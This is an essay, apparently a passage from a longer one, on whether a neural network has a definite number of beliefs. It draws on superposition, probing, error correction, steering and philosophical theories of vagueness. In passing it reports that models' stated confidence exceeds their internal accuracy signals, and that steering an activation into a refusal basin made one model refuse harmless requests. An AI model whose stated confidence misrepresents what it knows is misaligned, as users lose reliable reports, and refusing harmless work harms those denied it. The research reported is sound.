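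Causal theories, on which a state represents whatever normally causes it, have to exclude interference to explain how a state can misrepresent. Spanish text raises the French readout every time. If every regular cause counted, the French direction would mean "French or Spanish or any of a thousand other things", and it could hardly ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and causal theorists try to solve it by restricting which causes determine the content.

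On Fred Dretske's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a system represents that P if it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only if P holds, and that part is in that state. Some marine bacteria, for instance, contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which in the northern hemisphere guides them down and away from oxygen that is toxic to them. In a network, the function would have to come from training. If training gave the French direction the function of reaching a high value only when the text is French, then a readout of 0.2 is not the representing state. If its function is to vary in step with the probability of French, then 0.2 fully represents a particular probability. The theory allows borderline cases only if the function does not settle which values count as the representing state.

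In theories based on use, what the activity represents depends on its effects. One of Yetman's conditions for representing a feature is that the state plays a part in the mechanism behind the system's behaviour. If a later layer filters out the French readout of 0.2, that readout plays no such part. Yetman presents his conditions as sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails them may still represent something.

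Interference is sometimes too strong to filter out. In the pentagon, two active features gave an absent one a readout of 0.62. If later layers respond to that readout as they would if the feature were present, a theory based on use could count the absent feature's vehicle as present. Similarly, a bar magnet held next to a bacterium sends it the wrong way. In such cases looking active amounts to being active, and the resulting representation is false but as fully present as a true one. Strong interference could therefore change which beliefs a network has without making any of them partial.

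### Does activation strength track confidence?

Researchers have tested the low-confidence reading more directly than the other two. They train a probe to get a direction, then check whether an activation vector's position along that direction tracks how confident the model is or how confident it should be.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times and recorded how often the answers were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the activation vector's position along a single direction in one layer correlated with this success rate at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The vector therefore contained a graded signal of how likely the model was to be right.

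The model's stated confidence depended on a different direction. The two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar then added multiples of a stated-confidence direction to the activation vectors. On mathematics problems, this raised the average stated confidence of another model, Mistral-7B, from 65 percent to 99 percent, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 23 percent. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the same treatment moved the average on a general-knowledge test only between 62 and 77 percent. These interventions show that the direction affects the models' stated confidence. The correlation of 0.80 doesn't by itself show that the model uses its signal of accuracy for anything.

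*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also found that a forecasting language model had an internal signal that was more reliable than its stated one. Over 3,020 forecasts, the expected calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and actual success) was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the model's written probabilities. The two were about equally good at ranking likely successes above likely failures, but the written probabilities were too high when they were above one half.

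Other experiments suggest that models have separate internal representations of confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found directions for high and low confidence, and evidence that models store confidence early and retrieve it when they have to report it. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer and kept the probe fixed as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's readout moved with the answer the model kept, but the model's stated confidence did not.

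This is good evidence that activation strength can encode something like confidence, but it doesn't show that a weakly active feature is a proposition about which the network is unsure. The probes in these experiments found directions that many questions share. None found a direction for one particular proposition along which activity falls as the network becomes less sure. A network could represent doubt about whether a text is French by combining a strong French feature with a strong feature for uncertainty. Low confidence would then produce no weak activations.

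It is also unclear how closely these probes measure belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that probes for truth may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If so, a fluent false statement could score higher than an awkwardly worded true one that the model in some sense accepts.

### Being unsure and half having a belief

Even if a weak activation encodes low confidence in some feature, that would not make the attitude partly present, just as the chess program's credence of 0.8 did not make its judgment four-fifths present. In Chalmers's example, someone has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today. This person has a definite attitude to rain, and it may guide what they wear as reliably as certainty would.

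How confident someone is can also differ from how fully they have a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jessie, who believes that Stalin was a Tsarist mole among the Bolsheviks but recognises this as speculation, so she has the belief with modest confidence. Conversely, someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. Many people find it natural to say that this person does not believe the ticket will lose, even though they are more confident of it than of many things they do believe.

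One well-known way to connect the two scales is the Lockean thesis that believing something is having a sufficiently high credence in it. "Sufficiently high" is vague, as "hot" is, so a credence of 0.8 might be a borderline case of belief. A Lockean can therefore accept that it is vague which beliefs a network has. But the credence in such a case is exact and fully present. The vagueness comes from the word "believe" and doesn't require interference.

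In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied the Lockean idea to 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. They used statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For each statement, their probe gave three probabilities: that the model treats it as true, false, or neither. They counted a statement as a belief if "true" had the highest probability, and took the lowest probability of "true" among a model's beliefs as that model's threshold.

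The threshold could in principle be as low as one third. A statement with probabilities of 0.36 for true, 0.33 for false and 0.31 for neither counts as a belief, while one with 0.45 for true, 0.50 for false and 0.05 for neither does not, although its probability of being true is higher. The rule needs no fixed cutoff on the strength of belief and gives a definite answer unless there is a tie. But the definiteness comes from the probe, which has to choose one of three labels, so it isn't evidence that the model's own beliefs are definite. Dies and colleagues stress that the threshold depends on the model, the subject and the probe.

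They also measured how stable each belief was, meaning how often it stayed above the threshold when they paired it with another statement that the model did not reject. A model might be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but hold the second belief less securely because it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Strength predicted only 39 to 47 percent of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. In 83 percent of the combinations of model and subject, among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones shifted more when a user challenged them. If having a belief includes holding on to it under pressure, a single number for its strength leaves out much of what having it involves.

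### In-between believing

*Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) describes whether a representation occurs in a mind as "a discrete, yes-or-no phenomenon". The representations it discusses are sentences in a language of thought, much like the spreadsheet's sentences of machine language. If representations in networks are also either present or absent, the argument from interference fails, however graded the activity is.

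Schwitzgebel objects that believing itself is often not a yes-or-no matter. His 2001 paper *In-Between Believing* argues that people are frequently in states that neither "believes" nor "fails to believe" describes accurately. One of his later examples is Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her, and she is surprised when one makes an insightful comment. Another is Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed but drives toward it anyway the next morning.

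Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions. Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing in racial equality and lacks others. He compares asking whether she believes in it to asking whether a man of five foot eleven is tall. A yes or no may be enough for some purposes, but a careful speaker would give the man's height. He thinks a single number for degree of belief is often inadequate, partly because there are many ways to have part of a cluster. Juliet may be as confident in racial equality as anyone, so low confidence doesn't explain her case.

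He thinks that representationalists must accept in-between cases too, because they require a representation to play the role of a belief, and it can play only part of that role. In a network, a French feature might be active at full strength and lead the model to continue in French, but have no effect when somebody asks what language the text is in. The feature would definitely be present, but it would be unclear whether it played enough of the role for the network to believe that the text was in French. This is a better argument for vague beliefs than the one from interference, because it doesn't depend on weak activity.

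Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that in-between cases involve failures of access. They hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On this account, someone like Juliet has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, each fully present. She uses the first in speech and conscious planning, and the second in quick reactions.

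Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the same view of another of Schwitzgebel's cases, in which a person slowly loses the ability to recall somebody's name. The name may remain in memory while access to it declines. Access comes in degrees, since a representation can be available to more or fewer mental systems, under more or fewer conditions, and with more or less effort and effect on behaviour. Someone who recognises the name but can't recall it has lost some access to the representation but not the representation itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that everyday talk of belief often gives no clear answer in such cases, but they expect experiments to find definite underlying facts. For example, other things being equal, people should confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer.

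Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representationalists commit themselves too heavily to a particular picture of the mind's architecture. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that he would give up his own view if somebody could point to the structure a person has when they believe their daughter is at school. Interpretability researchers are looking for such structures in networks, where they can inspect every weight. The Othello experiment came close to finding one for the contents of a square on the board. Finding such a structure would count in favour of representationalism about that network, but it would not show that the structure is always either present or absent.

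The distinction between tokening and access works well for stored beliefs, because a memory can be complete even when it can't be retrieved. It is harder to apply to the activity in a network. The French feature's coefficient partly determines how many later components respond to it and how strongly, so a small coefficient usually means poor access as well. One philosopher could say that at a coefficient of 0.05 the French vehicle is wholly present but barely accessible, and another could say that it is barely present. They would agree about every activation and every effect on the output, so no experiment on the network could show which was right.

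## Does the network's own use of a feature settle whether it is present?

The argument for partly present beliefs assumes that any threshold for counting a feature as active is arbitrary. The most serious objection is that the rest of the network may set a threshold that isn't arbitrary. Suppose later layers respond one way to every readout below 0.5 along the French direction and another way to every readout above it. Then the threshold of 0.5 is a fact about the network rather than a researcher's choice, and the French feature is tokened whenever its readout exceeds 0.5.

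### Voltages and bits

The voltage on a wire in a computer chip can take any value within a range and always includes some noise. In one common standard for 5-volt logic, a gate treats any input below 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input above 2 volts as a 1. The same standard requires gates to put out less than 0.4 volts for a 0 and more than 2.4 volts for a 1. Up to 0.4 volts of noise can therefore enter between one gate and the next without turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, and the next gate brings the voltage back within the output limits.

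The standard does not guarantee how a voltage between 0.8 and 2 volts will be read. Every signal passes through this range when it switches, so a clock delays each step until the voltages have settled. A wire still at 1.4 volts when the clock ticked would be a real borderline case, but designers make such cases extremely rare. We treat a memory chip as holding a definite number of 1s even though its voltages are continuous.

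A neural network resembles a chip in this respect only if it has cutoffs, its readouts stay away from those cutoffs, and something removes the noise before it builds up.

### How a negative bias removes interference

In the pentagon network, a slightly negative bias before the ReLU pushed small positive readouts below zero. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a larger bias to do logic. If x and y are the readouts of two features that are each either 0 or 1, then

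$$\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Now suppose both features are absent but interference gives each a readout of 0.2. The sum is −0.6, so the output is exactly 0 and the interference is gone. If one feature is present and the other has a readout of 0.2 from interference, the output is 0.2, so here the interference gets through.

Two ReLUs together can clean up a single readout r at both ends:

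$$f(r) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(r - 0.25) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(r - 0.75)$$

This function gives 0 for any readout up to 0.25 and 1 for any readout from 0.75 upward, and rises in a straight line between them. It turns 0.16 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. A readout of 0.55 becomes 0.6, and three more rounds turn that into 0.7, 0.9 and then 1. Each round halves the range of starting readouts that still give a value between 0 and 1, so after ten rounds this range is about 0.001 wide. Borderline cases become rare, as they are in a chip, but a readout of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5.

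### Why many layers need error correction

Suppose a network has to check that 128 features are all present. It combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on for seven layers, using ReLU(x + y − 1) each time. All 128 features are present, but each has a readout of 0.99 instead of 1. The first layer's outputs are 0.98, and the shortfall doubles at every layer, so the next five layers output 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36. The seventh layer outputs 0, as if a feature were missing.

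Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can avoid this problem by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct errors. A correction layer reduces interference, provided the interference is already small. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with about N^(2/3) × k² dimensions can carry N features through a long series of logical steps and fail on only a negligible share of inputs. They also show that the readouts of present and absent features need a clear gap between them, like the 0.4-volt margin in a chip. If the two groups are separate but almost touch, the next layer may be unable to make "both features are present" readable.

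Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, design a different network that recovers every result exactly before passing it on. They also prove that, for the logical tasks they consider, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although the same neurons can store exponentially many. For 4,096 neurons the formula gives about two million features, but the proof does not determine the constant factor.

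These designs are theoretical, and they assume that each feature is either present or absent. They show how a network could keep such features distinct over many layers, but not that trained networks have them.

### The dispute over trained toy networks

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than it would have been if the network had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others, which they took as evidence that it was computing in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to a connection that bypassed the neurons and, in effect, mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

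*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* removed the connection. The network still handled half the inputs and ignored the rest when trained on the usual squared error, but it handled all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve sets. When the experimenters moved the activity caused by one input onto another input's set of neurons, the network's largest output became the one for the other input in every pair they tested.

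In this network, the discrete pattern of which neurons fire determines which feature is active, and how strongly they fire carries the feature's strength, which is continuous. Because the task required outputs that grow with the inputs, training did not push the network to sort the inputs into present and absent. The network also has only one layer of neurons, so it provides no evidence about whether trained networks develop the correction layers that the theory requires.

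### Stable regions in language models

If a language model corrects errors, small changes to an activation vector should have little effect on its output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this with pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They moved in small steps from one prompt's activation vector after the first layer to the other's, and ran the rest of the model on each mixture. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The jump was sharper in larger models (up to 7 billion weights) and became sharper during training. In untrained models the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

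This gate-like switch is between two whole contexts, not between the presence and absence of one feature. When the two prompts had similar meanings, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest model's output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues also found that hundreds or thousands of the model's internal units switched on or off during a move that produced only one jump in the output, so the cutoffs of individual units don't line up with the cutoff in the output. Most of the other model families they looked at behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

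Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, came closer to testing individual features. They estimated directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and particular languages in six models, pushed early activation vectors along them, and recorded how large a push it took to change a later layer by a set amount. They then divided the push between two directions. Let u and v be the parts of the push along each direction, measured in units of the push that would be enough on its own. They fitted the points at which the later layer responded to

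$$|u|^p + |v|^p = 1$$

If each feature had its own independent cutoff, p would be infinite. An equally divided push would then have to be 41 percent larger than a push along one direction, because each direction would receive only 1/√2 of it. If only the overall size of the push mattered, p would be 2 and the divided push would need no extra size. In general, the divided push must be larger by a factor of

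$$2^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}$$

The median p for their concept directions was 2.3, which means about 5 percent larger. For random directions, p was close to 2. The models therefore respond differently to concept directions than to random ones, but they are much closer to having no separate cutoffs than to having fully independent ones.

The true value of p may be higher, since the estimated directions probably differ somewhat from the features the models use. In a toy error-correcting network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. But even the exact directions required only 12 to 15 percent more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also had to choose how large a response counted as a change, separately for each pair of directions, because the models were far more sensitive to some directions than to others.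 Their results held when they halved or doubled this threshold. The experiment therefore shows that these directions are special, but it doesn't identify a cutoff set by the network itself.

The evidence most favourable to the logic-circuit comparison comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They passed circles of activation vectors through several layers and looked for regions where neighbouring vectors moved closer together, which they call basins, and regions where neighbours moved apart. Two vectors from real text usually lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while artificial vectors with similar statistics generally shared one basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, vectors from refusals and vectors from compliant answers lay in different basins. Pushing the vector at a single position into the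 refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

Finlayson and colleagues also found basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with the English basin covering by far the widest range of angles. A feature like "this text is in Greek" may therefore have a fairly sharp boundary in that model. But a basin draws nearby vectors together without making them identical, and some vectors still lie near a boundary. The result also covers only a few prominent properties of a text or reply, which may not be typical of the millions of features a model could have.

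### Turning a feature up gradually

Another way to look for cutoffs is to steer a model by adding increasing amounts of a feature's direction to the activation vector. If the feature has a cutoff, the model's behaviour should change suddenly at some amount.

Experiments that add a direction to a model's activations have found both gradual and sudden changes in behaviour. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to directions for five moral concerns, including care and fairness, almost in proportion to the amount added. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that autonomy and deference rose smoothly, then collapsed suddenly. For eagerness to use tools, moderate amounts made the model perform worse, and large amounts moved it into a new, stable pattern of behaviour. *Towards Understanding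 Steering Strength* (2026) reports that as the amount grows, words related to a concept become more likely, then less likely. At extreme amounts, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

Neither a smooth curve nor an abrupt one settles whether a feature has a cutoff. If each of a hundred prompts had a sharp cutoff at a different strength, the average over all of them would still rise smoothly. A model that always writes its highest-scoring word can switch abruptly from "yes" to "no" even if both scores change smoothly. These experiments do show that features don't all respond to steering in the same step-like way.

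### Is entry to the workspace all-or-nothing?

Perhaps the cutoff lies at the entrance to a shared part of the network, rather than in each feature. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious access in the brain, many specialised processes run in parallel and can all draw on a shared workspace. In this theory, a content becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters the workspace, through a sharp, competitive event called ignition. If a language model had a workspace of this kind, one could count the contents that had entered it.

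Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to calculate a direction. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before it answered. When they replaced that activity with the same amount along the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

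They then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part that a few of these token directions can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 or 7 percent of the variance. But when they replaced that part with the corresponding part from another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

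Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether entry to this workspace resembles ignition. In one experiment, they told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. It may have entered weakly every time or fully on some trials. Their test can't distinguish the two, because it counted a concept as present only if its token ranked first among all tokens, which reduces graded activity to a yes or no. In another experiment, a model silently counting the characters in a line of 40 had "forty" active along with 39, 41, 43, thirty and fifty. That looks more like an estimate with some spread than the entry of one definite content.

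The number of items in the workspace also depends on a limit the researchers chose. To list the items, they approximated the activation vector with usually at most 25 token directions. They observed that about this many were meaningfully active at a time, but they call the limit "somewhat arbitrary". The items are also mostly single words, such as "orange" or "panic", so even an exact count would be of concepts rather than beliefs.

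### Components with different cutoffs

Even if later components have sharp cutoffs, those cutoffs may differ. One component might make the model continue in French when the French readout exceeds 0.3, while another makes it answer "French" to a question about the text's language only when the readout exceeds 0.6. At 0.4, the feature would count as present by the first component's cutoff but not by the second's.

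The workspace study contains a real example. The researchers gave the model the same passage after two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the workspace. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammar both times, so whether a feature enters the workspace can't settle whether it is present in the network as a whole.

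Even when all the components respond, they may respond by different amounts. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) measured how steering along a direction for judging an answer correct changed the gap between the model's scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The same amount of steering had about five times as much effect in one answer format as in another. One unit changed the gap by 2.39 when the model had to reply yes or no, by 1.30 when it had to reply A or B, and by 0.46 when the meanings of A and B were swapped.

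*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activation vectors but don't change the output when someone steers along them. Hänni and colleagues explain how this could happen. A probe can read off whether any two features are both present even from an untrained layer with random weights, so it can find features that the network never uses. An account based on use handles these cases easily, because it counts a feature as tokened only if the network uses it.

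However, requiring that something actually use the feature at the time would be too strict. In the workspace study, the researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading a message. This strongly affected the reply only where the model had to name a thought it had detected. If presence required actual use, whether "lightning" was present during the message would depend on what the model had to write later. It is better to require only that some component would respond to the feature in the right circumstances, which fits the representationalist idea that a belief must be ready for use.

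### Components with no cutoff

Many components have no cutoff. A linear operation passes on a weak readout in proportion to its strength, and the smooth functions that many language models use in place of ReLU respond gradually. For these components, a feature's use comes in degrees, just as its activity does. If any response counted as use, however small, nearly every feature with a nonzero readout would be present.

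Even a neuron that switches on sharply may have no fixed cutoff for a particular feature. For example, the neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is the French readout and y is the readout for "contains a question", switches on only when x + y exceeds 1. A French readout of 0.4 is therefore enough if the other readout is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5. In a language model, a neuron's input is typically a weighted sum over the whole activation vector, so the French readout needed to switch it on depends on everything else that is active.

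A logic gate avoids this problem because earlier gates have restored each of its inputs to a clean 0 or 1. Error correction could do the same for features, but it would have to be much stronger than Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results suggest it is.

### Interference as a false belief

If noise raises a wire on a chip from 0.2 to 2.5 volts, the next gate treats it as a 1. The chip then contains a wrong bit, which has to be included in any count of its 1s. Similarly, if a network's use of a feature settles whether the feature is present, interference that crosses a cutoff counts as a false representation. If that representation also plays the role of a belief, the network has a false belief.

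In the pentagon, let feature 1 be "in French", feature 2 "contains a question" and feature 3 "mentions a dog". When a French text mentions a dog but contains no question, only feature 2 has a readout above 0.5. If later layers use a cutoff of 0.5 for every feature, they will respond as if the text contained a question and had none of the other features. Counting by coefficients gives two active features, 1 and 3, whereas counting by use gives only feature 2.

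In the million-feature example, the same cutoff gives a count of about 790 features, about seven-eighths of them false. The count is definite, but it is hard to accept as a number of beliefs, since a network that was wrong so often would hardly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy. A cutoff of 0.7 produces only a few errors, and training would probably favour a similar cutoff, since false features lead to bad predictions.

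Anyone who relies on the network's cutoffs to make tokening definite has to count every feature that crosses its cutoff as present, even if the crossing is due to interference. Excluding these false cases because the network never added those features to the activation vector would make presence depend on the coefficients instead of on the network's use of the features.

### Counting for one component at a time

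The remaining option is that a feature is present only relative to a component that uses it. The table lists the readouts of four features and the cutoffs of two later components, A and B.

| Feature | Readout | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B | Present for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In French | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A and B |
| Contains a question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A only |
| Mentions a dog | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B only |
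| Is about the weather | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Neither |

Two features are present for component A and two for component B, but only one is present for both. The network has three features if a feature counts when at least one component responds to it, and one if both must respond. All these counts are exact and describe the same activity. They differ because they measure different things, as counting contents and counting tokenings did earlier.

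For some purposes, one component matters more than the others. Someone who wants to know what a delivery drone takes to be true before it lands should count the features present for the components that steer it, whether or not the drone could report them. That count is definite only if those components have a sharp cutoff for each feature and no readout is close to its cutoff. If a component instead responds in proportion to each readout, there is no exact number of features present for it, even after we specify which component we mean.

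## If some beliefs are borderline, is their number indeterminate?

Even if it can be vague whether a network has a given belief, the number of its beliefs isn't necessarily indeterminate. That depends on how the borderline cases relate to one another and on what makes a statement about a borderline case true.

Suppose we count a network's beliefs at one layer and one position as it reads a letter. The network clearly believes that the letter contains a question, mentions a dog and is about the weather. Two more features, "is formal" and "is sarcastic", have strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, where 1 is full strength. Nothing in the network sets a cutoff, so both are borderline cases of belief. Does the network have exactly four beliefs?

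### Trying every way of drawing the line

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false under every such way, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view supervaluationism and each way of making the words precise a precisification. An acceptable precisification must respect the clear cases, so here it must count the three clear beliefs and exclude every clearly inactive feature.

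If each precisification is a cutoff on strength, a cutoff above 0.6 gives three beliefs, one between 0.4 and 0.6 gives four, and one below 0.4 gives five. "Exactly four" is therefore neither true nor false. "At least three" and "at most five" are both true. "Exactly three, exactly four or exactly five" is also true, although none of its three parts is true. That sounds odd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* repeats the philosopher David Lewis's comparison to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

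The claim that a network has a definite number of beliefs can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the network has some whole number of beliefs, which is true because every precisification of "belief" gives one. It can also mean that there is a particular number of beliefs the network definitely has, which is false. The argument from interference, if it works, counts only against the second claim.

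### Links between borderline cases

Fine's main reason for this view is that borderline cases can be logically related, which he calls penumbral connections. If a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no precisification lets both words apply. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is borderline, because both words apply on only some precisifications.

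Such links can change a count. Each row of the table has the three clear beliefs and two borderline ones, with a different link between the borderline two.

| Link between the borderline cases | Possible totals | "Exactly four" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4 or 5 | Neither true nor false |
| One counts whenever the other does | 3, 4 or 5 | Neither true nor false |
| At most one counts | 3 or 4 | Neither true nor false |
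| Both count or neither does | 3 or 5 | False |
| Exactly one counts | 4 | True |

"Is formal" is stronger than "is sarcastic", so a single cutoff that includes "is sarcastic" also includes "is formal". If the two were equally strong, the cutoff would include both or neither, and the total could not be four.

Exactly one of two borderline features may count as a belief. Suppose the features are "in Spanish" and "in Portuguese", and the activation vector lies near the boundary between the basins for these languages. If every reasonable boundary puts the vector in one basin or the other, the network has exactly one belief about the language. Which belief it has is vague, but together with the three other beliefs, the total is definitely four.

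This is a counterexample to the last step of the argument from interference, which says that if it is vague which beliefs are present, there is no fact about how many there are. The argument needs the additional premise that the borderline cases don't balance out in this way, which is plausible for a network with many unrelated borderline features.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. According to *primer on vagueness*, a message on a logic mailing list, they accept that there is an exact nanosecond at which a person stops being a child. *Against Vague Existence* (Sider 2003) explains Timothy Williamson's version, in which a vague word has many precisifications and one of them is its actual meaning, but we can't know which.

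On this view, the network has exactly four beliefs if the hidden cutoff for "belief" is 0.45, and five if it is 0.35. Either way, the claim that it has exactly four is true or false, so the number is determinate even though we cannot know it.

Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic and needs no truth values other than true and false. But people developed the word "belief" to talk about one another, and it is hard to see how their use of it could fix a cutoff between 0.44 and 0.45 in a neural network. An epistemicist can answer that something fixes the boundary even though nobody can say what does. Weatherson, discussing a book by the philosopher Rosanna Keefe, argues that the boundary's being unknowable doesn't explain why nobody looks for it. People often attempt the impossible, as Thomas Hobbes did when he tried to square the circle.

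Interpretability researchers look for cutoffs in the network. The cutoff that an epistemicist posits is part of the meaning of a word such as "belief", so even a complete account of how the network works might not reveal it.

### Adding up the strengths

Degree theories allow a statement to be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature's strength gives the degree to which the network has the belief. The simplest way to count is then to add up the degrees:

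$$1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 4.0$$

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh proposed this method, known as the sigma-count. It makes "exactly four" completely true. But if the weakest feature had a strength of 0.39, the sum would be 3.99 and "exactly four" would be completely false.

In *Fuzzy quantifiers*, Knoll and Glöckner found the same sensitivity when they applied the sigma-count to images of cloud over Germany. Two nearly identical images gave opposite answers to whether at least 60 percent of southern Germany was cloudy. In another image, the whole region was cloudy to a degree of only 0.1. The method rated the statement that about 10 percent of the region was cloudy as completely true, although no tenth of the region was cloudier than the rest. By the same arithmetic, a million features with a strength of 0.0001 each would add up to 100 beliefs, even though none of them would be close to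 being a belief.

But a sum doesn't show how the degrees are distributed. Theerens and Cornelis point out in *Fuzzy Quantifier-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets* that two people who are each tall to degree 0.5 give the same sum as one tall person and one short one. *Cardinality of Fuzzy Sets and Accumulation of Small Membership* (Bartl and Belohlavek, 2024) proposes a modified count to reduce the build-up of small degrees. *On the fuzzy cardinality of a fuzzy set* (2006) instead gives each whole number a degree to which it is the correct count.

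We can do this for the five beliefs with another of Zadeh's methods. The degree to which there are at least four beliefs is the fourth-highest strength, 0.6, and the degree to which there are at least five is the fifth-highest, 0.4. "Exactly four" means "at least four and not at least five". In the usual fuzzy logic, "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "and" takes the lower of two degrees, so the degree to which there are exactly four beliefs is the lower of 0.6 and 1 − 0.4, which is 0.6.

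| Number of beliefs | Degree of "at least this many" | Degree of "exactly this many" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

This is more sensible, since four is now the best answer without being completely true. The degrees in the last column add up to 1.4, so they aren't probabilities. If 0.6 and 0.4 were independent probabilities that the two beliefs are present, the chances of three, four and five beliefs would be 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24, and the expected number would be 4.0. That would be a good answer for someone who didn't know which beliefs were present, but in a borderline case there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about.

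This method still ignores the links between borderline cases. If "in Spanish" and "in Portuguese" have strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 and exactly one of them counts, "exactly four" should be completely true, but the calculation gives 0.6. Fine raises this objection against degree theories in general. If "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each half true, "the blob is pink and red" should be false, while "the blob is pink and pink" should be half true. The degree of an "and" statement therefore can't depend only on the degrees of its parts.

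### Why 4.0 is too precise

Degrees of truth also seem to be more exact than the facts allow. In *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, Marra (2013) asks what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Weatherson considers this the fundamental problem behind Keefe's objections to degree theories. If no fact settles whether "Kylie is happy" is true, no fact settles whether it is true to degree 0.314 either.

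Researchers can measure a neural network's activations to many decimal places, but this doesn't give a defender of degrees a definite total, because someone still has to convert the strength of each activation into a degree of belief. Suppose the two borderline features have coefficients of 3 and 2. If a coefficient of 5 or more counts as full belief, the degrees are 0.6 and 0.4 and the total is 4.0. If 4 is enough, the degrees are 0.75 and 0.5 and the total is 4.25. If we divide each coefficient by 5 and square the result, the degrees are 0.36 and 0.16 and the total is 3.52. The activations are the same in all three cases, and nothing about the network favours one conversion over the others.

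### Are the limits definite?

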